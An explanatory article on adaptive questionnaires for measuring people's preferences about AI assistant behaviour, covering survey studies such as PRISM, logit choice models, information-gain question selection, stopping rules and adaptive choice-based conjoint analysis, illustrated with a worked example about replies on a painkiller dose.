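# Adaptive questionnaires for eliciting human preferences about AI behaviour

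## Preferences about AI behaviour and how questionnaires measure them

In an adaptive questionnaire, a respondent's earlier answers determine the next question. In an eye test, for example, the patient says which of two lenses gives a sharper image, and the optician picks the next pair accordingly. Researchers can use the same technique to find out how people want artificial intelligence to behave, for instance how blunt an assistant should be, when it should refuse a request, or whether it should attach a warning to medical advice. Respondents tire and their time costs money, so researchers try to learn as much as possible about what each person values from a few questions.

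Developers have a practical reason to ask people how AI should behave, because human judgements shape much of the behaviour of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the model to produce outputs that the second program scores highly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write that the method appeals to developers because the goal is hard to write down by hand. A designer's formula for good behaviour usually has gaps, they explain, and training tends to produce models that exploit them.

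Another reason to measure these preferences is political. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that no single institution should decide the ideal behaviour for everyone. The company had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible replies to sensitive prompts, then compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI chose the prompts and adopted only some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, so the public's influence was limited. The earlier *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used public input more directly, by further training a language model on principles that members of the public had supplied.

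### Four ways of asking

The most common format shows the respondent two replies to the same prompt and asks which is better. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people find such comparisons easier than ratings and answer them more consistently. However, each answer carries little information and doesn't show why the respondent chose that reply. Ranking four replies, as OpenAI's participants did, gives six comparisons at once but takes somewhat more effort.

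In a second format, people rate individual replies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries converse with 21 language models and rate each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants so that they would not anchor on their earlier scores. The researchers preferred ratings because an analyst can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse, and because ratings show how strongly someone prefers a reply. They acknowledged that rating takes more thought and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

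Respondents can also judge attributes, the features of a reply. When asked directly how much each attribute matters, they tend to say that nearly everything does. In PRISM, the average importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness was in the high eighties out of 100. Conjoint analysis avoids this problem by estimating the value of each attribute from judgements of options that differ on several attributes at once. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) asked 55 participants to make eight choices each between two pictures of care robots that varied in style, size, means of locomotion and the room they stood in. It inferred how much participants valued a feature such as wheels from what they gave up to get it.

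Finally, a researcher can let people answer in their own words. This is now feasible on a large scale. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewed users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Open answers can reveal wishes that no questionnaire designer thought of, but someone then has to sort the text into categories.

### What people ask for in their own words

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the 1,500 open answers in PRISM by the values they mention. Participants had imagined telling an AI how to behave and written two to five sentences on the traits it should show, the behaviour they did not want, and any differences between settings. The answers average 40 words. One researcher coded all of them with an adapted version of ValueCompass, a list of values that builds on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of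 basic human values. A request for a value counted as 1, a mixed mention as 0 and a request for its opposite as −1. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and a language model coded the full set.

Agreement between coders was moderate. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.49 between the two people and 0.51 between the first coder and the language model on the full set. The first coder had also seen the model's results before making the full pass. Differences of a few percentage points between values therefore mean little, but the lead for truthfulness is far too large to be an accident of coding. Respondents asked for truthfulness most often (49%), followed by friendly helpfulness (23%), usefulness and politeness (22% each), safety from harm (21%), and ease of understanding (19%). The most common objection,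 from 18%, was to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users' opinions.

Respondents agree less about truthfulness than the number suggests. Most just wrote words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained themselves, some wanted all sides laid out so they could judge for themselves, some wanted reputable sources or expert consensus, and some wanted unwelcome facts without "political correctness". A reply that satisfies the second group could well annoy the third. Respondents disagreed more openly about guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will say or do. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. Many wishes were also conditional, with respondents wanting an AI to avoid something by default but do it on request. A single choice between two replies cannot record that distinction.

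Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these as top-of-mind answers, so the percentages reflect what people thought of first, not everything they wanted. The 51% who did not mention truthfulness presumably did not want false answers. When people in the same survey scored the importance of factual replies, the mean was almost 89 out of 100. PRISM's English-speaking crowdworkers wrote their answers in late 2023, when the first thing that came to mind may well have been news about chatbots inventing facts.

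What people say they value can also differ from what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 replies. Participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average. But among replies to the same prompt, those with one standard deviation more cautionary phrases were rated only 0.05 points higher on a 100-point scale. Replies with one standard deviation more refusals and disclaimers were rated 2.14 points lower. Replies that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, though the survey never asked about length.

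People may mean what they say about safety. The number of cautionary phrases in a reply was a poor guide to whether raters perceived it as safe, and stated priorities did match ratings when Chen and colleagues measured each attribute by other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the reply. Still, a person's statement that safety matters to them doesn't show how much they want a warning in a particular reply. In PRISM, warnings varied along with everything else that differed between two models' replies, so a researcher has to vary warnings deliberately to learn how much people value them.

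### Partworths and the probability of a choice

The running example is a user with a bad toothache who asks an assistant how many painkillers she can safely take in one day. The reply can be direct, giving a number, or general, explaining that doses vary and suggesting she ask a pharmacist. Either kind of reply can include or omit a warning about the signs of an overdose, which makes four possible replies.

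Write a reply as a pair of numbers x = (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is 1 for a direct reply and 0 for a general one, and x₂ is 1 for a reply with a warning and 0 for one without. A respondent's utility, a number standing for how much that person values the reply, is then

u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The weights w₁, for directness, and w₂, for the warning, are called partworths. Each is the utility that one level of an attribute adds relative to the level coded 0. For example, one respondent might have w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.5. Reply A, which is direct and has no warning, then has utility 1.2. Reply B, which is general and has a warning, has utility 0.5.

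This respondent will not choose A every time, because people misread, waver and click carelessly. A response model states how likely each answer is, given the utilities. The usual one is the logit model, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, applies to pairs of options in this form:

P(A over B) = σ(w·(x_A − x_B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The two utilities, 1.2 and 0.5, differ by 0.7, so the respondent picks the direct reply without a warning with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.7)), or about 0.67. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability. It assigns each option a strength, e^u, and the probability of picking an option is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, which here is e^1.2/(e^1.2 + e^0.5).

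The formula depends only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the probabilities. The size of the partworths is harder to interpret. Doubling both raises the probability from 0.67 to 0.80, but we can't tell from choices alone whether the person cares twice as much or answers with half the noise.

Adding up partworths also assumes that a feature's value doesn't depend on the other features. A warning might matter more, for example, when the reply names a number of tablets. An extra term, w₃x₁x₂, would capture that, but w₃ would also have to be estimated. In the conditional wishes in the PRISM answers, a feature's value likewise depends on what else is true.

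Simple addition can still predict people's preferences somewhat better than chance. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people ranked replies and rated criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own criteria. The researchers scored new replies by adding up the weighted criteria that each one met. In a follow-up study, people preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% by chance, and a logistic curve showed that they were more likely to prefer it when the gap in scores was wider. Because these scores average over many people, they cannot reflect how any one respondent differs from the group.

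### Learning from each answer

The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the partworths a respondent might have, perhaps based on earlier respondents. After each answer, each possible set of partworths becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicted that answer. The updated distribution is called the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next question.

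Suppose, as a simplified example, that there are only two kinds of respondent. Frank respondents have the partworths above, 1.2 for directness and 0.5 for the warning, while cautious ones have 0.3 and 1.5. Before the first question, a respondent is equally likely to be either kind. A frank respondent shown replies A and B picks A with probability 0.67, and a cautious one does so with probability 0.23. If the respondent picks A, the probability that she is frank rises from 50% to 0.67/(0.67 + 0.23), or 74%.

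One candidate for the second question offers a choice between a direct reply with a warning and a general reply without one. Both kinds of respondent like both features, so both would choose the first reply about 85% of the time, and the 74% estimate that she is frank would move by less than two points whatever she answered. The other candidate offers two direct replies, one with the warning and one without. The estimate would rise to 86% if she chose the reply without the warning and fall to 69% if she chose the one with it, so this question is the better use of her time.

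Real partworths vary continuously, so the posterior spreads probability over a range of possible values. In the approximation that Stanford's materials use, each answer adds precision (the inverse of variance) only for the features on which the two replies differed. Ten questions whose replies differed only in their warnings would leave the value of directness as uncertain as before.

### Why the choice of question matters

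With two attributes of two levels each, there are six possible pairs of replies, and a respondent could judge them all. With k such attributes, there are 2^k replies and 2^k(2^k − 1)/2 pairs, which soon becomes too many to judge as k grows.

| Two-level attributes | Possible replies | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 |

More levels make it worse. The care robots in *From Prompts to Preferences* had four attributes of three levels each, which allows 81 designs and 3,240 pairs. The whole study gathered 440 choices. This is less of a problem if utilities simply add up, because then there are only eight partworths to estimate (two per attribute, with the third level as the baseline). But each person gave only eight yes-or-no answers, which is very few for estimating eight unknowns, so a study of this size can describe the group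 much better than any one person in it.

In a fixed questionnaire, the researcher chooses the pairs in advance, so they have to suit everyone reasonably well. In an adaptive questionnaire, a computer updates the posterior over the respondent's utilities after each answer. It then looks for the pair with the largest expected information gain, which is the average amount that an answer would reduce uncertainty about those utilities. People who prefer frank AI behaviour soon see different questions from people who prefer cautious behaviour. How many fewer questions this takes depends on how much people's preferences differ. If everyone had the same preferences, a well-made fixed list would do about as well.

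Researchers can use simulation to test whether an adaptive method recovers a respondent's utilities efficiently. They invent respondents with known partworths, generate their answers from the logit model, and count how many questions the method needs to recover the partworths. Such a simulation cannot test whether asking questions changes the utilities, because the invented respondents' partworths are fixed. A real person may have no settled view on overdose warnings and form one while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient.

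*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) shows that a short note can shift such judgements. Adults in Bangalore were asked which of two chatbots' medical advice they would accept. In a first group of 100, most preferred advice that matched local habit, such as taking antibiotics for a common cold, over advice that followed clinical guidelines. A second group of 100 saw the guideline advice with a short note explaining, for instance, that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, and preferences shifted toward that advice. The note was part of the chatbot's reply, so it was fair for people to take it into account. If the same sentence had been in the questionnaire's instructions, it might have shifted the choices just as much, and an analyst would have recorded the shift as the respondents' own partworths.

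## Choosing the next question by expected information

The program that runs an adaptive questionnaire starts from the prior. It scores each candidate question, asks the one with the highest score and updates the posterior with the answer. It repeats these steps until further questions are no longer worth the respondent's time. Methods differ mainly in how they score questions. The most widely used score is expected information gain, which is calculated from entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

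### How much an answer reveals

If a question has two possible answers and the first has probability p, the entropy of the answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 73% chance has 0.84, one with an 88% chance has 0.53, and a certain answer has 0. The posterior's entropy is the sum of −P log₂ P over every possible set of partworths. A question's expected information gain is the posterior's current entropy minus its average entropy after the question is answered.

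Calculating the gain that way is laborious, because the program has to work out a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by turning the formula round. An answer tells us as much about the partworths as the partworths would tell us about the answer, so

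expected information gain = H(predicted answer) − average H(answer, given the partworths).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given everything recorded so far. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the partworths exactly, because people waver and misclick. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the respondent's partworths. The score is high when each plausible set of partworths predicts one answer with high probability but different sets predict different answers, which is why Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

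### Three questions about the toothache reply

Suppose that frank respondents now have partworths of 2 for directness and 1 for the warning, that cautious respondents have 1 and 2, and that a new respondent is equally likely to be either. The table compares three questions the program could ask her.

| Question | Frank: picks first reply | Cautious: picks first reply | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy given partworths | Expected gain (bits) |
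|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct without warning, or general with warning | 73% | 27% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Direct or general, neither with a warning | 88% | 73% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Two near-identical replies | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the top row, a frank respondent values the direct reply at 2 and the other at 1, so under the logit model she has a 73% chance of picking the direct one. A cautious respondent has the opposite values and a 27% chance of picking it. These chances average 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If we knew which kind of respondent was answering, the split would be 73 to 27 one way or the other, which is 0.84 bits. The question's expected information is the difference, 0.16 bits.

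The middle question does worse because both kinds of respondent like directness and will probably give the same answer. When the two replies are nearly identical, everyone chooses between them almost at random, so knowing the partworths wouldn't help to predict the answer.

Suppose the program asks the top question and she picks the direct reply. The probability that she is frank rises from 50% to 73%, and the entropy of the posterior falls from 1 bit to 0.84. The opposite answer would have lowered it by the same amount, so the average fall is again 0.16 bits. The program then rescores the candidate questions. Another choice between a direct reply and a warning, perhaps about a different medicine, would now lower the entropy by 0.13 bits on average, and the middle question would lower it by 0.02.

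An answer can therefore be hard to predict without being informative. The answers to the top and bottom questions are equally hard to predict, but a respondent could judge any number of pairs of near-identical options without revealing anything about what she values.

### Rules that look only at the predicted answer

Uncertainty sampling ignores this distinction. It uses only the first term of the formula, so it picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Truong's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, list three versions: highest entropy, smallest gap between the two likeliest answers, and lowest probability for the likeliest answer. When there are only two possible answers, all three pick the question whose predicted split is closest to 50–50.

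The same slides contain an example in which the two approaches choose different questions. Two equally plausible models of the respondent put the chance of a certain answer at 60% and 80% for one question, and at 40% and 50% for another. The averages are 70% and 45%, so uncertainty sampling picks the second question, whose average is closer to 50%. But the models' predictions differ more for the first question, which is expected to give 0.035 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for the second. If every answer were equally noisy, the second term would be the same for all questions and the two rules would always agree. But some choices between replies get noisier answers than others, and Houlsby and colleagues describe how rules like uncertainty sampling keep returning to the cases with the noisiest answers.

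Volume removal, a popular rule in robotics, has the same weakness for a less obvious reason. After an answer, the program multiplies the weight of each possible set of partworths by the probability that set gave to the answer. This shrinks the total weight, and the rule picks the question that should shrink it most. (The polyhedral methods of conjoint analysis similarly cut away regions of possible partworths.) In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a question with identical options achieves the maximum expected reduction. Every set of partworths gives each answer a probability of 50%, so either answer halves every weight and leaves the relative weights, which are all that matter, unchanged.

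For a choice between two options, the expected shrinkage is 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the first answer. Volume removal therefore ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search usually stops at another question before it reaches the highest-scoring one, which is useless.

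They also tested whether people notice the difference. Fifteen participants judged pairs of movements in two simulated tasks, and twelve did so with a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, half chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier, and in the simulated tasks they reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. They also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later version of the work, likewise found that the robot learned faster with information gain.

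These samples are small, and robot movements are an unusually bad case for volume removal because a computer can generate two that are nearly identical. This problem doesn't arise when a researcher writes the four toothache replies by hand, but it can when a language model writes them, since two of its answers to the same prompt may be paraphrases of each other.

### Fisher information and D-optimal designs

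Statisticians have an older measure of what an observation reveals. Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the answers change when the partworths change a little. For a choice between two replies under the logit model it is

p(1 − p) x xᵀ,

where x is the difference between the two replies' features and p is the probability of the answer at the current best estimate of the partworths. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, and Stanford's course materials accordingly advise measuring where uncertainty is highest. But that advice holds only if x stays the same. Near-identical replies have an x close to zero and so carry almost no Fisher information, however evenly people split between them.

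With several partworths, Fisher information is a matrix, and the researcher needs a rule for turning it into one number. A D-optimal design maximises its determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region where the partworths probably lie. An A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the partworths, and an E-optimal design improves the direction that the data pin down worst. The D-optimal score for adding one pair has a simple form:

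log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the posterior. The quantity xᵀΣx is the variance of the difference in utility between the two replies. A pair scores well if we know little about which reply she values more, and by how much, and if the answer is not a foregone conclusion.

When the posterior is roughly bell-shaped, half of this score approximates the expected information gain. In the toothache example, each partworth has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25. With base-2 logarithms, the formula gives 0.16, 0.03 and 0 bits for the three questions, the same as the exact calculation.

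The approximation is inaccurate when respondents differ greatly. Suppose a frank respondent's utility for the direct reply is 5 higher than for the general one, and a cautious respondent's is 5 lower. The formula then gives 1.43 bits, but the exact figure is 0.94, and a choice between two replies can provide at most 1 bit. The error matters most at the start of an interview, when the posterior is widest and the best estimate of the partworths, on which p depends, is little more than a guess.

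### Aiming at the answers that matter later

Selecting questions by information gain about the partworths treats all partworths as equally worth knowing. A question about humour could reduce the posterior's entropy as much as a question about warnings, but it would be wasted if the assistant will only answer medical questions and never joke.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed scoring a question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the answer to another question, drawn at random from the cases where the predictions will be used. They call this the expected predictive information gain. In their experiments with classifiers, the ordinary score favoured obscure items. Larger pools of candidates contained more of these, so the ordinary score performed worse as the pool grew, sometimes worse than picking at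 random.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues) applied the idea to preferences. The designer supplies a measure of how similarly two sets of weights behave, such as whether they rank the same options in the same order, and the program asks questions until the plausible sets behave alike. In one test, the program asked simulated raters to compare comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions. It then predicted their preferences among comments on a philosophy forum better than a program that maximised information about the weights.

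How much this helps depends on how much the questions differ from the cases where the answers will be used. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that in linear models, such as the additive one in the toothache example, learning the parameters usually improves all predictions together. Ellis and colleagues still found an advantage with linear weights, but in that test the later cases differed systematically from the questions.

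The designer also has to decide which later cases count. A sample drawn from an assistant's everyday traffic would give almost no weight to rare requests, including some where a developer most needs to know what people want, such as a question about a dangerous dose.

### The cost of scoring every question

In most realistic models the program can't calculate the posterior exactly, so it keeps a sample of possible sets of partworths. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) uses a particle filter, which weights each set by the probability of the observed answer under that set, then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. Scoring a question means calculating the probability of each answer under every sampled set. Ten two-level attributes allow 523,776 pairs, so scoring them all with a sample of 1,000 requires more than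 500 million probabilities while the respondent waits.

One remedy is to search only part of the list. Fukuda and Inoue sort the candidates by the number of options they offer, divide them into blocks and score one question from each. The program then takes most of its further candidates from the most promising block and a few from the others, in case that block was a poor choice. They also multiply each question's information gain by the probability that people will answer it, which the program estimates from how often they have skipped questions with that many options. A choice among eight replies may be more informative than a choice between two, but that advantage can disappear if half the respondents skip the longer question. Fukuda and Inoue tested the method in simulations of a population's average preferences, not on real respondents, who can get tired.

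Another remedy is to construct the best question directly. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) represent the respondent and the options as points in a space, and assume that people prefer the option closer to their own point. Their method, Info-Synth, places the midpoint of the two options at the current best estimate of the respondent's position. It then separates the options along the direction in which that position is most uncertain, so it only has to find the distance between them. If the researcher has a fixed set of options, the method selects the available pairs close to this ideal pair and calculates the exact information gain only for those.

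### Options that are too far apart

The distance matters because Nadagouda and colleagues also changed the response model. A common version of the model assumes the same noise for every pair, so answers become more reliable as the options get further apart. The program therefore tends to pick extreme comparisons. They argue that people also struggle to compare options that have little in common. A respondent may not know how to choose between a one-line answer stating a dose and an essay on how painkillers affect the liver.

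In the confidence-aware model, noise grows with the square of an option's distance from the respondent. For example, with a single dimension, a logistic curve and a noise setting of 1, a respondent one unit from the midpoint of two options picks the nearer one 73% of the time if each option is also one unit from the midpoint. This falls to 57% if each option is either a tenth of a unit or ten units from the midpoint. Under this model, the most informative pairs are therefore moderately different.

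On synthetic data in four dimensions, Info-Synth estimated the respondent's position more accurately than random pairs did. It also beat an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy, but the two did about equally well when there was little noise, and the earlier method was designed for a different response model. With summaries of Reddit posts, represented as points in 128 dimensions, the filtered version predicted choices about as accurately as scoring every available pair, in much less time. That test used one randomly selected person. In a third test, which involved tuning a simulated robot's controller, Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every condition.

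The speed result is solid. The response model has less support, because the experiments compare ways of choosing questions and do not measure whether people answer more erratically when the options are far apart. Applying the model to AI replies also requires a space in which the distance between two replies matches how different they seem to a reader.

### Features the respondent did not look at

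The logit model assumes that the respondent weighs every feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) multiply each feature's partworth by an attention weight, which is zero if the respondent ignored that feature in that question.

This can change which question is best. Suppose the respondent with the toothache question skims the replies and notices only whether they contain a warning. The expected information from a choice between a direct reply without a warning and a general reply with one falls from 0.16 bits to 0.03, because directness no longer affects the answer. A choice between a direct and a general reply, both without warnings, now provides no information.

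Worse, if a frank respondent sees only the warning, a program that assumes full attention will classify her as cautious. She picks the general reply with the warning 73% of the time, exactly as often as an attentive cautious respondent does. Repeating the question would keep raising the probability the program assigns to her being cautious.

Merker and colleagues studied robots that first watch a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop, and then ask questions about features the demonstrations neglected. They changed the robot's prior to keep what it had learned about well-covered features, assume nothing about neglected ones and set irrelevant ones close to zero. Maximising information gain then led the robot to ask about the neglected features without further instruction. In simulations, the new prior beat the standard method by 13% on average after five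 questions. The robot could also tell the person which feature it was unsure about, and the information-gain calculation then assumed that the person considered only that feature.

In a study with 12 participants, the new prior and the explanations each helped the robot recover the right weights, and the two together helped more. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation. However, the researchers had told participants what to value, so the study did not test how well the method recovers people's own preferences.

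Explanations also had drawbacks. In some of the simulations, their benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about one feature don't show how to weigh it against the others. One participant said they liked weighing the features themselves. In a survey of people's own views, pointing to a feature could also suggest that it ought to matter.

### The first question, and looking one question ahead

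Respondents assigned the same prior get the same first question, since there are no answers to adapt to yet. The quality of that question and the next few depends on the prior. A prior based on similar respondents can shorten the questionnaire by several questions, but if the prior is wrong, the program uses its early questions to correct it.

A clever rule for choosing questions may not be worth using at first if there is no earlier data. Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025), in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, cite benchmarks from other areas of machine learning in which random selection beat well-known active rules when the budget was small. Their method finds the direction in which the items vary most and starts by assuming that people rank items along it. This worked with simulated answers on data about financial credibility and socio-economic status,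 where the assumption makes sense because income, schooling and housing tend to improve together. But AI replies may vary most in length, in which case the questionnaire would start by assuming that people rank replies by length, even though nobody had suggested that they do.

To test whether a method's choice of questions helps, a researcher should compare it with random questions and update the posterior the same way for both. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes this comparison. Without it, the researcher can't rule out that an improvement came entirely from a good prior.

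Every score in this section evaluates only the next question. Planning a whole sequence would require considering every possible answer to every question and every follow-up, which is feasible only for tiny problems. Bıyık and colleagues argued that choosing one question at a time is nearly as good, because a question from a fixed list never adds more information after other questions than it would alone. However, Ellis and colleagues write that no guarantee is known for choosing questions one at a time by information gain. When each question depends on the last answer, a surprising answer can make the next question more valuable than any earlier one was.

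### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. Another is to stop at a chosen level of certainty. In the toothache example, each answer to the choice between directness and a warning either multiplies or divides the odds that the respondent is frank by 2.7. Reaching 95% certainty takes three more answers in one direction than in the other, which requires about six questions on average.

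Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, for example for the respondent's time, and stop when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. They prove that this rule is optimal, but only compared with asking a further list of questions fixed in advance. An adaptive questionnaire can sometimes do better. When the program assigns a 95% probability to the respondent being frank, the best next question is expected to yield 0.030 bits, so the rule stops if the penalty is 0.031 bits per question. But there is a 29% chance that her answer would lower that probability to 88%, and a further question would then be expected to yield 0.069 bits. Asking one more question, and a second only if the first answer lowers the probability, yields 0.050 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.040 bits. The rule is still sensible, but it can stop too early when a program is nearly certain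 and might be wrong.

A developer may only need to know which of several behaviours a respondent likes best. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, designed a method for this. After each answer, the program ranks the options again and asks the respondent to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. It stops when there is at most a 10% posterior probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than the true best option. In simulations, this saved 11% to 36% of the comparisons that the program could have asked for after an initial set. The leader was more than 5% worse than the true best option in at most 9.5% of the runs that stopped this way.

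How much a questionnaire can be shortened depends heavily on the data. *VISTA* (2026) stopped after an average of 8.1 out of 131 questions from one values survey. On another dataset, however, the usual stopping rule in computerised testing, which ends the test once the standard error is small enough, never took effect.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also explain why a rule based on the posterior remains valid when earlier answers determine the questions. The program chooses each question using only answers already recorded, so the choice adds no information about the respondent, and the posterior is the same as if someone had fixed those questions in advance. This does not hold for the usual standard errors and claims of unbiasedness, which describe what would happen over repeated surveys with fixed questions. The posterior is only as good as the prior and the response model. If respondents are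 noisier than the model assumes, the program will reach its 95% threshold and stop too soon.

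## Adaptive choice-based conjoint analysis

Market researchers were tailoring questionnaires to individual customers long before anyone asked people to judge chatbots. Their most common method is choice-based conjoint analysis, in which respondents choose between options instead of rating them. "Adaptive choice-based conjoint analysis" refers to two quite different ways of tailoring this method. One is a commercial interview that starts from the respondent's ideal product and changes the type of question as it proceeds. The other is a group of mathematical methods that always use the same type of choice question and calculate which options to show.

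### From balanced pairs to a structured interview

Richard Johnson developed the commercial interview's predecessor, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, for personal computers in the 1980s. Respondents first rate the levels of each attribute and state how much the difference between the best and worst level matters to them. The program turns these ratings into rough partworths. It then shows pairs of options that differ on only a few attributes, and respondents mark on a scale how strongly they prefer one to the other. After each answer, the program re-estimates the partworths and looks for another pair whose options should be almost equally attractive. This rule, called utility balance, can bias the estimates. Finally, respondents say how likely they would be to buy each of a few products, and the program uses these answers to calibrate the scale of the partworths.

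Johnson and his colleagues later tried three times to bring utility balance to choice questions, but found no consistent improvement, according to *A New Approach to Adaptive CBC* (Johnson and Orme, 2007). In one attempt, the questions became more efficient according to the statistical formula, but the predictions got no better. Johnson and Orme suspected that the formula didn't describe the respondents accurately. Adding up partworths implies that enough good features can make up for a bad one, but many respondents seemed to screen the options on a few features and ignore the rest.

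Johnson and Orme's evidence was suggestive. Respondents took about 18 seconds to choose between four detailed descriptions of laptops, which is hardly enough time to read them. For 80% of respondents, Johnson and Orme could account for every choice in 18 questions by assuming the person looked for at most three features. But when they simulated a respondent who weighed everything, two features out of 37 were enough to account for all the answers, so a simple rule that fits someone's choices may not be the rule that person used.

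Johnson and Orme therefore stopped looking for more efficient pairs and designed an interview that would hold people's attention and let them state their screening rules. Both worked for Sawtooth Software, which sells the interview.

### The interview, stage by stage

Sawtooth Software's *The Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint (ACBC) Technical Paper* (2014) recommends the interview for products with about five attributes or more, so the toothache reply needs more features. Besides directness and the warning, suppose that the reply can have a plain or sympathetic tone and may or may not end with a question about the user's other medicines. It can also cite nothing, link to the official leaflet, or claim that a doctor has checked it, and the questionnaire tells respondents that the claim about the doctor is false. These features give 48 possible replies. Reading time can take the place of a product's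 price, since most of the features make the reply longer.

First the respondent builds the reply she likes best. She picks a level for each attribute and sees how much reading time that level adds. Say she wants a direct, plain reply with a warning and a link to the leaflet, and no question at the end.

This stage is informative because she has to give something up for the features she picks. Without that trade-off, her picks would show which levels she likes but not what she would give up for them. Johnson and Orme found that the building stage contributed more than any other to predicting choices of laptops. In a second study, of recreational equipment, it contributed least, which they think is because price mattered less to those respondents. A few seconds of reading may matter even less to someone with a toothache.

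Next the program generates variants of the reply she built. With five attributes, the software lets at most three change, and if at least two must change, there are 30 variants. She sees a few at a time and marks each as "a possibility" or not, without having to choose between them. Because every variant is based on the reply she built, that first choice may also anchor her later answers.

Asking about replies close to a respondent's favourite keeps the questions relevant, but it reveals little about replies she dislikes. This matters little to a laptop maker, which wants to sell people something they like. An AI developer may also need to know which of two unwelcome replies people mind less, for instance when the assistant can't safely give the reply they would prefer.

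During the screening, the program looks for patterns in her answers. If she has rejected every reply with the false claim about a doctor, it asks whether that feature is totally unacceptable. If she has accepted only direct replies, it asks whether directness is a "must have". She might confirm the first rule and decline the second, because she prefers direct replies but would accept a general one. The program offers only rules that fit her answers so far, and she can confirm only one per screen. Johnson and Orme added these limits because respondents in Adaptive Conjoint Analysis had been quick to call features unacceptable when they probably just disliked them.

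Once she confirms a rule, the program marks every remaining reply that breaks it as rejected. The 2014 version of the software generates new variants to replace them, so she spends her time on replies she might want.

The replies she marked as possibilities then enter a tournament. She sees three at a time and picks the best, and the winners meet in later rounds until one is left. With 12 replies, this takes six choices. The screen greys out any feature that all three replies share. By this stage the replies often share the features she cares about most, so she has to choose based on the others.

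In an optional last stage, the respondent says how likely she would be to buy each of a few options or, in a study of AI behaviour, to use an assistant that replied that way. The analyst uses these answers only to estimate how good an option must be for her to prefer it to choosing none.

### From answers to partworths

Respondents answer different kinds of questions in each stage, but the analyst can treat almost every answer as a choice and fit one logit model to all of them.

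| Stage | How the analyst treats the answers | What they reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Building | One choice per attribute, between levels with their costs | Which level she prefers at that cost |
| Screening | One choice per reply, between the reply and a fixed threshold | Whether the reply as a whole is good enough |
| Rules | Rejections of all remaining replies that break the rule | Strong dislike of a feature |
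| Tournament | Ordinary choices among three replies | How she trades the other features against each other |
| Last stage (optional) | A separate calculation after the partworths are known | When she would rather have nothing |

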